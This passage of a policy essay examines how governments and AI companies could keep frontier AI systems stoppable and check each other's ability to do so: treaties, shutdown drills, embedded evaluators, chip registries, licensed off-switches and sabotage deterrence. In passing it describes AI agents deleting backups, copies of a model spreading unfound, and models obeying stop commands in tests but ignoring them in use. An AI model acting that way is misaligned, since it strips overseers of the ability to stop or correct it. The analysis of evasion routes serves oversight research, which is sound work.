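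The signatories asked for the ability to slow down and didn't promise to slow down themselves. This fits the argument for reciprocity, but it also means every company could support the statement and carry on as before until the international arrangement existed.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having developers coordinate the pace of their work, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to accept evaluators too.

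The evaluators are the easiest part for a company to adopt on its own, because they needn't slow it down much. Coordinating the pace of development is harder. Perez describes a system of shared "capability checkpoints", which would presumably require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Each company would need to know that the others were stopping at the same checkpoints. Competitors that agree to delay products may also break competition law, so they might need a government's permission.

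Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company will sometimes wait without an agreement, but not that it would do so when a rival was about to overtake it, the situation Amodei's proposal is meant to address.

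Trump rejected new guardrails within two days of the essay. He wrote that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). After meeting Xi in November, he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He still ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would allow an incident channel or a tested shutdown, which cost comparatively little, but probably not a long pause in training.

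Perez objects that these proposals concern how quickly companies develop new systems and don't settle who should stop a system that is already running. Slower development would give companies more time to build and rehearse ways to stop their systems, but it wouldn't make them do so. Delaying the cloud agent's successor by a year, for example, wouldn't make it any harder for the current agent to delete the backups.

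### A treaty to halt the most advanced AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead an agreement to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Owners of large numbers of AI chips would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI systems.

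The treaty would bind governments, which would then have to restrain their own companies. This answers Thierer's complaint that American law doesn't reach Chinese developers. The treaty wouldn't directly require anyone to be able to stop a running model, although governments would find it easier to shut one down if they knew where the chips were.

The main objection is that the two governments don't want such a treaty. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead and that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would therefore require the United States to give up the chance to extend its lead and China to accept second place.

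Others may object to the powers that enforcement would require. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually allow more dangerous models. Governments could keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Either policy would affect many more people than the few companies that build frontier models today. A duty to keep and test a working way to stop AI systems would be much less intrusive, but it would leave each country free to build whatever it believed it could stop.

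## How could one party check that another can still stop its systems?

A rival has little reason to trust a party's promise to stay able to stop its AI systems unless it can check. Checking is unusually hard because this ability depends on software, permissions and practice. Suppose the company in the cloud example takes away the engineer's right to withdraw the agent's keys, so that nobody interrupts the savings. An administrator can make this change in a minute and reverse it when an inspector arrives. The servers use the same power and do the same work either way. A team that rehearsed a shutdown last week also looks the same from outside as one that has never rehearsed.

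The other party may also have systems it hasn't declared, and testing the stops on declared systems gives no protection against those. Inspectors therefore have to search for undeclared systems as well as test the stops on declared ones. Most of the proposed methods help with only one of these jobs.

### How quickly must someone notice?

In the repeated game between two developers, one that secretly removes its controls gains a point a period until its rival notices, and loses a point a period from then on. The earlier threshold of 1/2 assumed that the rival would notice after one period. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the gains are worth

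1 + δ + ... + δ^(k−1) = (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ)

The losses in all later periods are worth δ^k/(1 − δ). Cheating isn't worth it if the loss is at least as large as the gain, so restraint holds only if

δ^k ≥ 1/2

| Periods before the rival notices (k) | Lowest discount factor (δ) that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In other words, a point that the developer will receive when its cheating is discovered must be worth at least half a point to it today. The developer that saw a 60 per cent chance of an unbeatable lead within a year had a discount factor of at most 0.4, which is too low for restraint to hold if its rival needs a year to notice the cheating. If that chance builds up steadily over the year, restraint can hold as long as the rival notices within about nine months. Faster checking can therefore save an agreement even if neither side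 becomes more patient or trusting.

These figures apply if removing the controls causes no accident losses for the cheat (c = 0). If c is 0.5, δ^k only has to reach 1/4, and the threshold for δ when k = 4 falls from 0.84 to 0.71.

Inspections can also come at random. If they have a probability p of catching a cheat in each period, restraint holds when δ is at least 1/(1 + p). A one-in-four chance gives a threshold of 0.80, slightly lower than the threshold when cheating is certain to be discovered after four periods. But in this simple game a single false accusation ends cooperation for good, so a real agreement would need a way to question a suspicious result before anyone retaliated.

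### Watching a shutdown

The most direct test is to ask the other party to stop a running system while an inspector watches. The inspector could choose the system and time how long staff take to halt every copy, cancel its queued jobs and reach a safe state. California's proposed tests of shutdown plans would be a domestic version of this. Unlike an inspection of the equipment, a drill tests the permissions, the procedure and the people together.

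One successful drill is weak evidence of reliability, though. A stop that fails 5 per cent of the time would pass ten drills in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The inspector would need 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 5 per cent.

Drills also have to come as a surprise. A party that gets a day's warning has time to turn on permissions it normally leaves off. If its controls are off half the time, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five surprise drills will happen while they are off.

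A drill can't show whether staff would stop a system without a request from outside. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders could have halted their test but decided to let it run, even though they might well have passed a drill the day before.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains something close to a witnessed shutdown. If the treaty's technical body can't otherwise be sure that chips aren't doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors, or another method the body has approved, must then continuously confirm that the chips stay off. Confirming that chips are off is easier than checking that someone could switch them off in an emergency, and it works even if the software on them resists, but it covers only the chips being monitored.

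### Evaluators inside AI companies

To learn whether staff would act on a warning, an outsider has to see the warnings they receive and the decisions they make. Placing evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes, could provide that access.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, but generally can't see customer data, legally protected exchanges with lawyers or model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact passages only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

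OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encouraged its models to work against the company's intentions, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the evaluators are well chosen, but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

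Apollo will assess four claims, but none is about how quickly OpenAI could stop every copy of a model. A claim about this would be an obvious addition, since OpenAI needed ten days to find the last copy in July. Evaluators could time a search for all the copies of a model, and read the records of past alerts to see how often staff ignored them.

The companies still control much of what evaluators can see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before it signed its agreements. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this and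 says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

A law could make access depend less on a company's goodwill. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits starting in January 2028.

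Evaluators can test the models themselves, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from the results about settings other than the one tested. A model that obeys every stop command in an evaluation may therefore still ignore one in actual use.

A rival government would want more than this. Neither Chinese nor American officials would have much reason to rely on a nonprofit from the other country that works inside a company there by invitation. Bessent's plans for the US-China dialogue, as The Straits Times reported them, didn't mention inspections.

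### Inspecting data centres and counting chips

Governments have more experience of inspecting buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could start immediately, if countries let them in, by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors also check a data centre's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear sites.

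Inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. Electricity records and infrared images can help reveal a large undeclared data centre in the meantime. But electricity use alone can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

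Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if prohibited work was rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of both training and other jobs. It would flag about 59 jobs, of which about 50 would not be AI training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents tracking chips as more promising than searching for secret data centres. Many small data centres can increasingly work together as one, whereas the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. A registry could track each chip from the factory until its destruction.

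Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

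Drills and evaluators can easily miss computing that a party does in secret. Counting chips limits how much of it there could be, though it doesn't show whether anybody can stop the models running on those chips. The count has to be very accurate, because even a registry that covers 99 per cent of a country's million chips leaves 10,000 unaccounted for.

### A chip that needs permission to run

A more ambitious idea is to build an off-switch into the chip and give someone other than its owner a say in whether it keeps running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that works only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

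Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the part of the chip it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
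4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until it receives another licence.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would let him sign licences.

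Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie suggests that a licence could last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't immediately shut down legitimate work. But a long licence also makes the switch slow. Even with 12-hour licences, a chip that had just received one could run for another 12 hours after the authoriser decided not to renew it. The intrusion into Hugging Face spread in about that time, so the switch would have been little use unless someone had noticed the attack almost at once.

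It also halts everything on the chip, so the engineer in the cloud example would still need her own way to stop the agent. This kind of licensing is better suited to ending a dangerous training run or disabling a stolen data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a "pause button" that governments could use even after companies have installed the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a milder version, in which an unlicensed chip would continue at reduced capacity.

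### How ready are these methods?

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Inspecting data centres, closing cloud accounts |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, locating chips with software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Off-switches in chips, meters that count a chip's operations |
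| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the few governments that could now require such controls may no longer be able to.

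Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), proposed a quicker version, intended to be in use within a year, ideally through an update to chips that companies already owned. He now warns that sophisticated attackers could defeat this version by physically attacking a single weak point.

Most of the hardware mechanisms Ansari surveys would monitor training, but an emergency stop usually concerns a model that is already running. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies Ansari's scale to running models and adds a way to check them by monitoring their written reasoning. Its top rating means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, which may not withstand a determined cheat. Methods that depend on a commercial provider are also less effective when people run open-weight models on their own hardware.

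### Could a party hide its chips?

A state that wanted to cheat could spread its work over many small sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can train models as capable as the best ones. But running a finished model generally takes fewer chips than training it, so even a modest hidden supply of chips could be dangerous.

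Secret projects also need people and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip can expose cheating even when the sites are small. If a project employs 200 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. In a country that punishes informers severely, each person's chance might be 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one report would fall to 18 per cent. Checks on AI chips would also fail if cheats could use thousands of ordinary consumer devices instead.

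Someone could also tamper with declared chips. Ansari accepts that a government with a specialised laboratory could alter or probe individual chips, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. A flaw planted during design or manufacture would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart a sample of chips to look for such changes. Ansari aims for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is a more realistic goal than making a chip that nobody can break.

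### Would inspections reveal military secrets?

No military wants a rival to study its data centres, especially if the rival could learn how to shut down its AI. MIRI's draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A party could also share only whether its system stopped in a drill and how long that took, without revealing how the controls work. But the inspectors would still have to know that the drill used the real system.

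Technology may eventually solve part of this problem. Google DeepMind staff quoted by MINT Research say that in a recent pilot, the developer "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That protects the evaluator's secrets, but a military would want to protect its own. Some chips already have a sealed area that could in principle prove a fact about a model, such as its result in a safety test, without revealing the model. Ansari says this needs more research before rivals could rely on it, partly because current versions don't support work spread over several AI chips.

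Auditing isn't ready for opponents who cheat either. Ansari describes a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues don't think that level is feasible yet. Rivals may have to settle for counting the chips used in military systems and testing shutdowns only at civilian sites.

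### What if someone steals the keys?

A thief who copied the authoriser's signing key could license any number of chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable them. To guard against both, Petrie proposes keeping backups in secure hardware in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

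Suppose five parties each hold a key and any three can issue a licence. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of theft, a thief has about a 0.12 per cent chance of getting three. This also protects against lost keys, because the chips stop by accident only if three parties lose theirs. The risk would be much higher if all five used the same storage device and it had a flaw.

### Could the authoriser use the switch for coercion?

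In a dispute over trade or territory, whoever signs the licences could shut down another country's data centres by not renewing its licences. Ansari thinks many states will find this unacceptable, particularly while the United States dominates the supply of AI chips. The IAEA, a common model for AI inspection, has no power to switch off a member's nuclear plants remotely.

Dividing the keys among governments helps, but every way of dividing them has a drawback. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, three allies can shut down the other two governments' chips. If each government can license its own chips, no other government can shut them down. Ansari reports that proposals for joint control exist but that nobody has worked one out in detail.

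A country that fears coercion will also try to make its own chips. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation. Off-switches imposed on one side could have the same effect, and would then cover fewer of that side's chips. They are more likely to work if every party's chips are subject to the same rule. The United States would then also need foreign signatures to run its data centres, which its current government seems very unlikely to accept.

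### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that can't inspect a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a stand-off based on such threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it may soon exist between the major powers, and say they are analysing it rather than advocating attacks.

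They argue that a state that built superintelligence could threaten the survival of the others, either by using it to dominate them or by losing control of it. The others, they argue, could discover the project in time and disable it, because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. If every state knows this, none will expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none will make one.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher describe how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. They think a regime like this may be the default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and do enough damage in response.

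Even with this threat, states therefore still need information about each other's projects. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of discovering a rival's project in time, and a 70 per cent chance of disabling it once discovered. The project would still succeed 51 per cent of the time, and the rival might accept those odds if it considered defeat intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and joint off-switches to make the stand-off more stable, but these raise the same difficulties of secrecy and control.

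*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already know about the threat and take it seriously. Deterrence is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making it easier to build advanced AI. Sabotage could also lead to a wider conflict, although the paper acknowledges that an uncontrolled race carries that risk too. If deterrence did slow development, researchers would have more time to work on safety.

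MAIM is a particularly poor way to protect human control over systems that are already running. A rival's spies may notice a large new data centre, but they are much less likely to notice that a company has stopped asking its engineers to approve an agent's actions. An attack is also a poor substitute for having an engineer stop the system, because it could disable the monitoring or interrupt a system that other people depend on, while copies of the agent keep running somewhere the attacker doesn't know about.
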